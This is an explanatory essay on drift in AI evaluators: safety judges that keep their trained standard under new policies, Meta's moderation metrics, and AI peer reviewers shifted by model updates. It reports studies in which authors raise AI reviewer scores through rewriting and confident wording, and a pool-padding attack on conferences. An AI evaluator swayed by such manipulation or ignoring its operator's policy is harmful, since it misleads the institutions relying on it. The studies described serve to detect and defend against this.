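A category that never changes is a problem when the platform changes its rules. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 AI judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether requests to a chatbot were safe, changing either the information about a request or the policy for judging it.

For requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, many of which used local terms, the judges kept over 70% of their verdicts when the prompt included additional information. Most of the judges probably knew the terms already, so the unchanged verdicts don't necessarily show that they ignored the information. They were about twice as likely to change a verdict on English requests built around slang and events from after July 2024, which were less likely to have been in their training data. For these English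 requests, relevant explanations raised the average F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of violations caught, by 0.06, and irrelevant explanations did little harm.

The judges did worse with new policies. One version declared every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, even a request for help. These policies required changing over 15% of verdicts on the multilingual requests, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. They were about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one, which suggests that they had been applying a standard from their training.

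The judges could follow the new rules. When the researchers kept the same definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with classes 1 and 2, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The word "unsafe" evidently led them to keep applying the old standard.

Detailed rules made a large difference in the Bluesky result, which seems to conflict with this finding, but those rules mostly refine standards of harm that the models already applied, while the altered policies contradicted them. A platform with unusual rules should therefore test an AI moderator on the posts where its policy departs from common practice. Overall agreement with human labels could be high because most posts are easy, and a matched removal rate would be even weaker evidence that the moderator follows the policy.

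### How Meta changed its thresholds

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published the most detailed recent account of a platform changing its thresholds. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks. In January 2025 it announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal and severe violations, and that it would rely more on user reports for the rest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company switched off some error-prone systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. Meta also uses LLMs to take posts out of the human review queue when they are very likely harmless.

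Meta's moderation mistakes in the United States halved between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. Removals of hateful posts on Facebook fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

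The digital rights group SMEX objects that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. This is a sound objection to counting mistakes, since a company that removes half as many posts with the same accuracy will also make half as many mistakes. The share of removals that are correct is more informative. Meta put it at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for mid-2026. Removals have therefore probably become more accurate since December 2024. But a stricter threshold alone can make removals more accurate while missing more violations, as the example with a million posts showed.

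Catching more violations with fewer mistakes is evidence that an evaluator is better, not just stricter, because changing the threshold can't produce both. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports this result for adult sexual solicitation, where newer AI systems caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. When nearly everything is harmless, any error rate that counts all posts will be tiny, even if most removals are mistakes. In the invented example, a platform that wrongly removes 999 of a million posts could report the same figure, though 55% of its removals would be mistakes.

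Average prevalence can also hide harm that falls on a few people. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a count of abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers. Violent threats rose from 1,800 before Meta's policy change to 7,600 afterwards, and hateful comments rose from 6,900 to over 30,000. The report attributes the increase to the policy, but a comparison of two periods can't rule out other causes, such as a more heated political climate or more comments overall. Whatever the cause, an increase of this size would barely change a prevalence figure that covers every view on Facebook.

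### Measuring prevalence and mistakes

Meta estimates prevalence by having reviewers label samples of content, and it counts views, so a violation that a million people see weighs more than one that nobody sees. Sampling avoids the main flaw of the removal rate because it includes posts that nobody reported. But it takes a lot of labelling. To estimate a prevalence of 0.07% to within 0.005 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a platform would need a simple random sample of about 1.1 million views. It can use a smaller sample if it samples suspicious posts more heavily and then gives each of them less weight.

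A change in labeling can shift measured prevalence as much as a change in content can. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to changes in reviewer training and review procedures. Meta also announced that AI would help measure prevalence in its next reports. Facebook's figure for the same category then fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026. Meta credits the LLMs it used to find more violations, but some of the fall could come from the change in measurement. Having people and AI label the same sample would separate the two effects.

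Appeals are a poor substitute for sampling when estimating how often a platform removes posts wrongly. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If half of the wronged users appeal and a tenth of the others do, there are 50 justified appeals and 90 unjustified ones. A platform that decides every appeal correctly would then reverse 36% of the appealed removals, though only 10% of all its removals were wrong. The reversal rate would also change if appealing became easier, even if moderation stayed the same. After Meta's change in January 2025, both appeals and restored posts decreased, as one would expect from fewer removals alone.

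The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. The breakdown is valuable because a system can be accurate on average but hardly work in one language. But an error rate based on successful appeals covers only the removals that someone contested. To estimate missed violations too, a platform has to relabel random samples of the posts it left up in each language.

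## Drift in acceptance rates and what it does to institutions

Suppose a conference keeps its AI evaluator's acceptance threshold fixed, and the share of papers accepted rises from 25% one year to 35% the next. The submissions may have improved. The evaluator may have started giving higher scores to papers of the same quality, perhaps because its supplier replaced the model. Or authors may have learned to write in a way that the evaluator scores highly.

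The acceptance rate is the same in each case, but the accepted papers are very different. The figures below use the 1,000-paper example, in which 250 papers were good and the threshold was 0.98.

| What changed in the second year | Papers accepted | Of which good |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 | 127 |
| The share of good papers rose from 25% to 54% | 350 | 275 |
| The evaluator scored every paper 0.32 points higher | 350 | 158 |
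| Weak papers became more polished and scored 0.45 points higher on average | 350 | 127 |

If the submissions improved, the conference has a good reason to accept more of them. If the evaluator became more generous, raising the threshold by 0.32 undoes the change. If weak papers became more polished, no threshold restores the old selection, because the evaluator now ranks papers less accurately.

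The size of the jump helps identify its cause. This evaluator accepts only about half of the good papers, so the share of good papers would have to more than double to raise the acceptance rate by ten points. That is unlikely in a single year, whereas a modest shift in scores is enough to produce the same rise. When a weak evaluator's acceptance rate jumps, the chairs should therefore suspect the evaluator or the writing before they conclude that more of the papers are good.

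### What a model update can change

Model updates can move the acceptance rate by far more than ten points, in either direction. The largest changes Guo found were falls of more than 50 points, between versions of Claude Opus and between versions of Gemini. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, all five model version changes made scoring harsher or more lenient, and the direction varied even within one model family. Agreement with human scores rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by a larger amount with Sonnet 4.6.

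*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes between updates that move the whole scale up or down, updates that change how the judge combines its criteria, and updates that change how finely it tells items apart. A new threshold fixes only the first kind. After the update from Mistral 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the scores in one test were the same number, so any threshold would accept nearly everything or reject nearly everything.

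Guo's audit, in which models rated papers and estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions, shows that an update can make a model harsher in two ways. It can raise the percentile a paper needs for a favourable rating, or it can lower the percentiles the model assigns. Opus 4.6 gave a favourable rating to any paper it placed above the 42nd percentile, while later Opus versions had thresholds between the 52nd and the 58th. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen had similar thresholds, at the 60th and 62nd percentiles. But Flash placed the median paper at the 75th percentile and Hydrogen placed it at about the 57th, so Hydrogen rated far fewer papers favourably.

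The update from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 changed the ranking of papers less than it changed the share favoured for acceptance. On 57 papers, that share differed by 44 percentage points between the two versions, while their percentiles had a rank correlation of 0.73. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 for one and 0.94 for the other, so the update also changed the ranking.

A newer model isn't always a more accurate judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), successive releases of the MiniMax model differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. An institution that switches models in the middle of a round may therefore change its standard without becoming more accurate.

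### Telling the causes apart

The simplest way to check whether an evaluator has changed is to rescore anchor items, such as some of last year's papers. If they now score higher, the evaluator has changed. This check catches changes to the prompt, the software around the model, and the model itself, even if the supplier keeps the model's name the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to separate a change in the judge from a change in the system it judges, and tests both a replaced model and a stricter scoring prompt.

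Suppose a conference rescores 200 ordinary papers from last year, 50 of which the evaluator accepted the first time. If the evaluator has since become lenient enough to accept 35%, it would now accept about 70. Some papers will cross the threshold by chance, but in both directions. If a typical re-run moves ten papers up and ten down, the net change has a standard deviation of about 4.5 papers, so a rise of 20 is clear evidence of drift.

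How much drift a conference detects depends on its choice of anchors. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 was 68 points on Guo's main sample of ICLR 2027 submissions, but 14 points on 21 decided papers from ICLR 2026. A conference that had used those older papers as anchors would have detected about a fifth of the drift. Anchors should therefore resemble the current submissions, especially in how many fall close to the threshold, and some should be recent.

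A new model may also have read about the anchors during training. Opus 5.5 recognized 28 of 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers from their titles alone, and named the correct first author all 27 times it offered a name. It recognized none of 20 invented titles. If a model scores an anchor differently because it knows whether the paper was accepted, the score will change even if the model's scale hasn't. Unpublished papers, used with their authors' permission, would be safer anchors than famous ones.

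Anchor papers from last year can't show whether authors have since learned to please the evaluator, because those papers are written in last year's style. To find out, a conference needs people to judge a random sample of this year's papers without seeing the AI scores. It should mix in papers from last year and hide the dates, so that a change in the judges' standards isn't mistaken for a change in the papers.

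| AI scores for last year's papers | Human scores for this year's papers, compared with last year's | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than before | No better | The evaluator became more generous |
| Unchanged | Better | The submissions improved |
| Unchanged | No better | The evaluator rewards something new that people don't |

More than one cause can be at work, so the sizes of the changes matter as well as their direction. Small changes are hard to detect. A conference would need people to judge about 1,250 papers from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of qualifying papers from 25% to 30%, even if every judgment were correct.

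One of Guo's results resembles the last row of the table. Among 1,000 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ranked papers first posted online from July 2026 about 5 percentile points above earlier ones with the same average human rating. Authors may have been adapting to AI reviewers, or using AI tools whose style the models rate more highly. The later papers could also be better. Human ratings at ICLR are so noisy that two papers with the same average rating can differ a lot in quality, so adjusting for the rating removes only part of any quality difference between earlier and later papers.

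### Estimating the qualifying share from the acceptance rate

An institution that knows its evaluator's error rates can use the acceptance rate to estimate what share of items actually qualify. This method, called the Rogan–Gladen correction, comes from medicine, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Let q be the qualifying share, s the share of qualifying items that the evaluator accepts, and c the share of other items that it rejects. The accepted items are the qualifying ones it lets through plus the others it fails to stop:

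acceptance rate = q × s + (1 − q) × (1 − c)

Solving for q gives

q = (acceptance rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose an evaluator accepts 40% of a pool, and tests have shown that it accepts 90% of qualifying items and rejects 75% of the others. Then the share of the pool that qualifies is q = (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23%. In a pool of 1,000 items, about 231 qualify, and the evaluator accepts 208 of those and 192 of the other 769, which makes 400 in all.

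This evaluator would accept 25% of a pool in which nothing qualified and 90% of a pool in which everything did. If its acceptance rate fell to 20%, the formula would return a qualifying share of −8%. A negative share is impossible, so this result would suggest that the error rates have changed.

The correction magnifies uncertainty. Dividing by 0.65 turns each percentage point of acceptance into about 1.5 points of qualifying share, and with the weaker evaluator in the 1,000-paper example it would be 2.9 points. The error rates are also estimates. If they were measured on 100 qualifying and 100 other items, the 95% confidence interval around the 23% would run from about 13% to 33%.

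The error rates can also change with the pool, which is a more serious problem. Suppose 23% of items still qualify next year, but the others are better written and the evaluator rejects only 65% of them. It now accepts 48% of the pool. With the old error rates, the formula gives a qualifying share of 35%, so the institution would report a large improvement even though the share was still 23%.

A more generous evaluator would distort the formula's result in the same way, because it accepts more items of both kinds. The correction assumes that neither the evaluator nor the writing has changed, so it can't show which change caused the drift. It belongs after the anchor and human checks, and should use error rates measured on current items.

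González and colleagues tested the wider family of methods for estimating how common a class is. These methods exist because counting a classifier's positive decisions carries the classifier's bias into the estimate. Many that worked well when only the proportions changed did worse when the items themselves or the meaning of the classes changed, and none was robust to every kind of change tested.

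### Scores that rise without better research

Several experiments measure how much authors could gain by adapting to an AI reviewer. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI models rewrite 60 ICLR papers without adding experiments. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstracts of 100 papers, most of them rejected conference submissions. The table also includes the score gap between confident and cautious wording from the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues. All scores are out of ten.

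| Study | Papers | AI reviewer | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | 60, rewritten throughout | Two GPT models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.45 on average |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | 80 rejected conference papers, abstract only | Gemini 3 Flash | +1.31 among papers with a significant gain |
| | The same papers | GPT-5.4 Mini | +0.88 among papers with a significant gain |
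| | 20 journal papers, abstract only | Gemini 3 Flash | +0.66 among the four with a significant gain |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | 504, confident against cautious wording | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.4 on average |
| | The same papers | GPT-5.5 | +0.1 on average |

The gains in the abstract study look larger partly because they leave out the papers that didn't clearly benefit. About 38% of the conference papers had a statistically significant gain from at least one of three rewrites. Luck alone would produce at most about 15%, so the effect is real. If the other papers gained nothing, the average gain over all 80 was about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT-5.4 Mini, much like the result for papers rewritten throughout. Among papers the AI had firmly rejected at first, more than half improved significantly.

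Journal papers were harder to shift. With GPT-5.4 Mini, only one of the 20 had a significant gain. The abstract makes up a smaller part of a long journal article, which may explain the difference.

Small changes in score can change many decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of the 504 papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious version, so its acceptance rate was 18 percentage points higher for the confident versions. For GPT-5.5, the difference was less than 5 points. Authors who already write normally would gain much less from sounding more confident, because only two of the six AI reviewers scored the confident versions significantly higher than the original papers. All six scored the cautious versions lower than the originals.

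Rewriting can also make a paper clearer, which merits a somewhat higher score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 works, point out that a changed score on unchanged research doesn't by itself show whether the cause was clearer presentation or manipulation. But clarity is a poor explanation for the abstract study, where the scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation, although only the abstract had changed. Baumann and colleagues also report that many of the more substantial edits in their rewritten papers introduced interpretations that the results didn't support.

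Authors seem to lose little by admitting a paper's limitations. Guo deleted the statements of limitations from 21 papers and compared the result with deleting the same amount of background text. The average percentile changed by less than 1.5 points, and the difference could have been chance. Authors therefore have no good reason to hide a paper's weaknesses from these models.

### Reviews that become more alike

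As AI takes on more reviewing, the acceptance rate can drift even if no model changes. Baumann and colleagues found that GPT reviewers gave ICLR papers an average score of 7.3, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. Replacing one of four human reviewers with such a model would raise a paper's average by about 0.75 points, and replacing two would raise it by 1.5. Using one of the stricter models from late 2026 could lower scores instead.

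*Homogenization or Epistemic Pluralism*, a simulation presented at a sociology meeting in August 2026, tested panels with different proportions of human and AI reviewers, using data from a large computer science conference. As the AI share grew, decisions became more positive and reviews more alike, and applied topics gained at the expense of foundational and critical work. The published abstract doesn't include effect sizes, but the shift away from foundational work fits the earlier finding that an AI ranking accepted far fewer learning theory papers than people did.

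Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews are by converting each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then comparing the lists. A similarity of 1 means two reviews match completely.

| Reviews compared | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Different reviews of the same paper | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Reviews of different papers | 0.47 | 0.65 (GPT-5.1), 0.55 (Claude) |

Some of this similarity is only shared phrasing. One stock question from Claude appeared in 21.7% of papers' reviews, while no phrase from human reviewers appeared in even 1%. But the gap grew when the team compared only the weaknesses and questions, so the criticisms are more alike too. In real ICLR 2026 reviews the difference was much smaller (0.486 for reviews a detector classed as fully AI-generated, 0.467 for the rest). People choose different models and prompts, which probably preserves some variety.

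Similar reviews are a problem because a committee relies on its members to notice different things. Baumann and colleagues accept that people are inconsistent and biased, but argue that their errors vary and partly cancel out, while errors that AI reviewers share do not. Attempts to please a reviewer are also more likely to work across AI reviewers, since a style that suits one model often suits others, while one that pleases one person may annoy another. This is the strongest argument against relying on one evaluator, and improving the models won't necessarily solve the problem.

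Their comparison of predictive power is less convincing. On 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI review, the average human score predicted ICLR's decision with an AUC of 0.82, and the average AI score did so with an AUC of 0.71. But only about a fifth of all reviews were AI-generated, so the human average usually drew on more reviews, which alone would make it less noisy.

Papers may also become more alike. After rewriting, the average similarity between the 60 papers' opening sections rose from 0.497 to 0.529. In *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, Wilder worries that researchers will write to match what a few LLMs rate highly. The evidence so far shows that researchers have an incentive to do this and that rewritten papers become more similar, but not that a whole field has changed its research to get better AI reviews.

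### What a fixed rate conceals

A conference could prevent drift in its acceptance rate by moving the threshold every year until it accepts exactly 25%. England's experience with teachers' grades shows why that is tempting. But the number of good papers accepted would still change, and nobody would see it:

| What changed in the second year | Papers accepted | Of which good |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 | 127 |
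| The share of good papers rose from 25% to 54% | 250 | 206 |
| The evaluator scored every paper 0.32 points higher | 250 | 127 |
| Weak papers became more polished and scored 0.45 points higher on average | 250 | 97 |

Holding the acceptance rate fixed works perfectly when the evaluator has only become more generous. When the submissions have improved, the conference turns away 335 good papers and has no sign of the change. When weak papers have become more polished, it accepts fewer good papers than before, while its selectivity looks unchanged.

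Something like this may have happened at ICLR. Between 2024 and 2026, submissions grew from 7,237 to 18,790, while the acceptance rate fell only from 31% to 27%. According to *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, the score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance fell by 0.33 to 1.09 points across 14 research areas. Without anchors, nobody can tell whether ICLR was accepting weaker papers or reviewers were giving lower scores to papers of the same quality.

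The same study looked for signs that rapid growth had lowered quality, and found that the acceptance rate fell no faster in areas that grew more. This is weak evidence that quality held up, because an area's acceptance rate can stay steady as its papers get worse if the committee lowers the bar. A steady overall rate can also hide large changes within individual areas. The acceptance rate for papers on graph and geometry learning went from 4.9 percentage points above ICLR's average in 2024 to 5.9 points below it in 2026.

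### Padding the pool

A fixed acceptance rate also gives people a way to raise their own chances. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who submits large numbers of worthless AI-written papers, expecting them all to be rejected. The attacker wants to enlarge the pool so that a conference with a fixed rate has to accept more of the genuine papers.

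Let α be the target rate, Nh the number of genuine papers and Na the number of padding papers. The conference accepts α × (Nh + Na) papers in total. If reviewers reject all the padding, every acceptance goes to a genuine paper, and the effective rate for genuine authors is

α × (Nh + Na) / Nh = α × (1 + Na / Nh)

With a target of 25%, 10,000 genuine papers and 2,000 padding papers, the conference accepts 3,000 papers. The acceptance rate for genuine papers is 0.25 × 1.2 = 30%, though the conference still reports 25%. Without the padding, it would have rejected the extra 500 papers. If each padding paper needs three reviews, the attack also wastes 6,000 reviews.

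The attacker shares this benefit with every other author, which makes the scheme less attractive. Someone with ten typical papers would gain half an acceptance on average. Shan and colleagues cite systems that produce AI-written papers for $2 to $15 each, so 2,000 papers would cost roughly $5,000 to $30,000. The return is better for someone whose papers would fall just below the usual threshold, since the extra places go to those papers.

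A stronger objection is that conferences have limited capacity. If a conference accepts 2,500 papers however many are submitted, genuine authors still face an acceptance rate of 25%, and the padding only lowers the reported rate to 20.8%. The attack therefore depends on the conference accepting more papers when it receives more submissions. NeurIPS has grown in this way, and its 2025 chairs said that space had hardly affected their decisions, so limited capacity doesn't protect every venue.

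Conferences could also remove the padding before they count submissions. Shan and colleagues reply that AI-text detectors make mistakes, that attackers can adapt to them, and that checking thousands of suspicious papers would exhaust the chairs. These are real problems, but imperfect screening would still help. In the example, catching half of the padding would cut the effective rate from 30% to 27.5%.

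Nobody appears to have observed such an attack. As a small test, Shan and colleagues had an automated system submit one paper, which they promptly withdrew. The test shows that a program can submit a paper, but not that anyone could submit 2,000 unnoticed. Wang, Li and colleagues warn against treating proof that something can be done as evidence of how common it is. Their survey found good evidence that AI has increased the production of papers and that authors can manipulate AI reviewers, but much less evidence of how authors respond to new rules.

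If AI tools lead thousands of people to submit weak papers in good faith, a conference with a fixed acceptance rate will lower its standards just as it would under a deliberate attack. This is a more immediate reason to stop tying the number of acceptances to the number of submissions.

### Carrying a standard from one model to the next

To prevent drift within a round, a conference can use one version of the model throughout and record the version, the prompt and the settings. Otherwise, a switch like the one from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 could reverse most of the evaluator's verdicts halfway through.

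Keeping the same model for years has its own drawback, because authors can study a model that doesn't change. Wang, Li and colleagues note that tests of an AI reviewer can overstate its reliability once authors can query it and adapt. Suppliers also withdraw old models. A sensible compromise is to hold the model fixed during each round and replace it between rounds.

A conference that changes models can use anchor papers to carry over the old standard. If the old model accepted 50 of 200 anchor papers, the conference sets the new model's threshold so that it also accepts 50 of them, and applies that threshold to this year's submissions. This is rate matching on the anchors instead of on the new pool. It corrects for differences in leniency between the models but lets the acceptance rate rise if the papers are better. Padding the pool with worthless submissions doesn't move the threshold.

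Setting a new model's threshold by percentile works only if the model scores finely enough. By raw ratings, the two Opus versions in Guo's audit made the same accept-or-reject decision on 32 of 56 papers, and the older version accepted every paper they disagreed on. When each version instead accepted its own top 30% by percentile, they agreed on about 46 of the 56, while two random selections of that size would agree on about 32. Using percentiles made the versions more consistent with each other but did not clearly change how well they matched human scores. A conference should therefore also check the new threshold against current human decisions.

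Even with anchors, an evaluator can score a paper higher for its style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues recommend testing AI reviewers on versions of a paper that differ only in style. A conference could run this test before each round and exclude any model whose decisions change too often. It can also leave decisions on papers near the threshold to people, since small gains in score are most likely to change the outcome there.

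Submission caps address padding more directly. With a limit of ten papers per verified author, 2,000 padding papers would require at least 200 identities. The limit depends on reliable identity checks, and it may inconvenience large research groups. Fees, which the IJCAI conference introduced for 2026, make padding expensive but also burden researchers with little funding. Shan and colleagues also suggest announcing a range for the number of acceptances before submissions arrive. That removes the benefit of padding, though in a strong year it could force the conference to reject good papers.

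### Checking human scores against their reasons

Human scores drift too, and AI might help detect it. *Peer Review Should Be Calibrated via LLM Scoring*, a position paper at ICML 2026, proposes that an LLM read the strengths and weaknesses in each human review and estimate the score they support. Suppose a reviewer gives a paper an 8 but describes problems that would normally earn a 5. The conference would respond to the 3-point gap by asking for a better justification or a revised score, and people would still make every decision.

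The proposal uses AI for a narrower task than judging a paper, and it leaves the reviewer free to explain a gap. It could also help a conference compare years. If similar criticisms came with a 5 in 2025 and a 6 in 2026, reviewers have probably become more generous. The position paper applies the method to ICLR reviews from 2023 to 2025 and simulates asking reviewers to reconsider. This is a reasonable start, and a trial with real reviewers would show whether they correct their scores or only rewrite their reasons to fit.

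The LLM's own scale can drift, however. Guo had two versions of Opus rate the same written critiques. The newer version favoured acceptance 17 percentage points more often when the models saw only the critique, but 14 points less often when they also saw the paper. If a conference switched to a model that gave every critique one point more, overly generous reviewers would seem more reasonable and strict ones would face more challenges. The conference would need to rescore a fixed set of old reviews with each new model, just as it rescores old papers.

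The check also takes the reviewer's criticisms as given. If a reviewer overlooks a fatal flaw and gives a high score, the LLM would find no gap between the score and the stated reasons. In Guo's experiments, much of the difference between model versions came from which weaknesses they listed. A conference that only compared scores with stated reasons would have missed that part of the drift.
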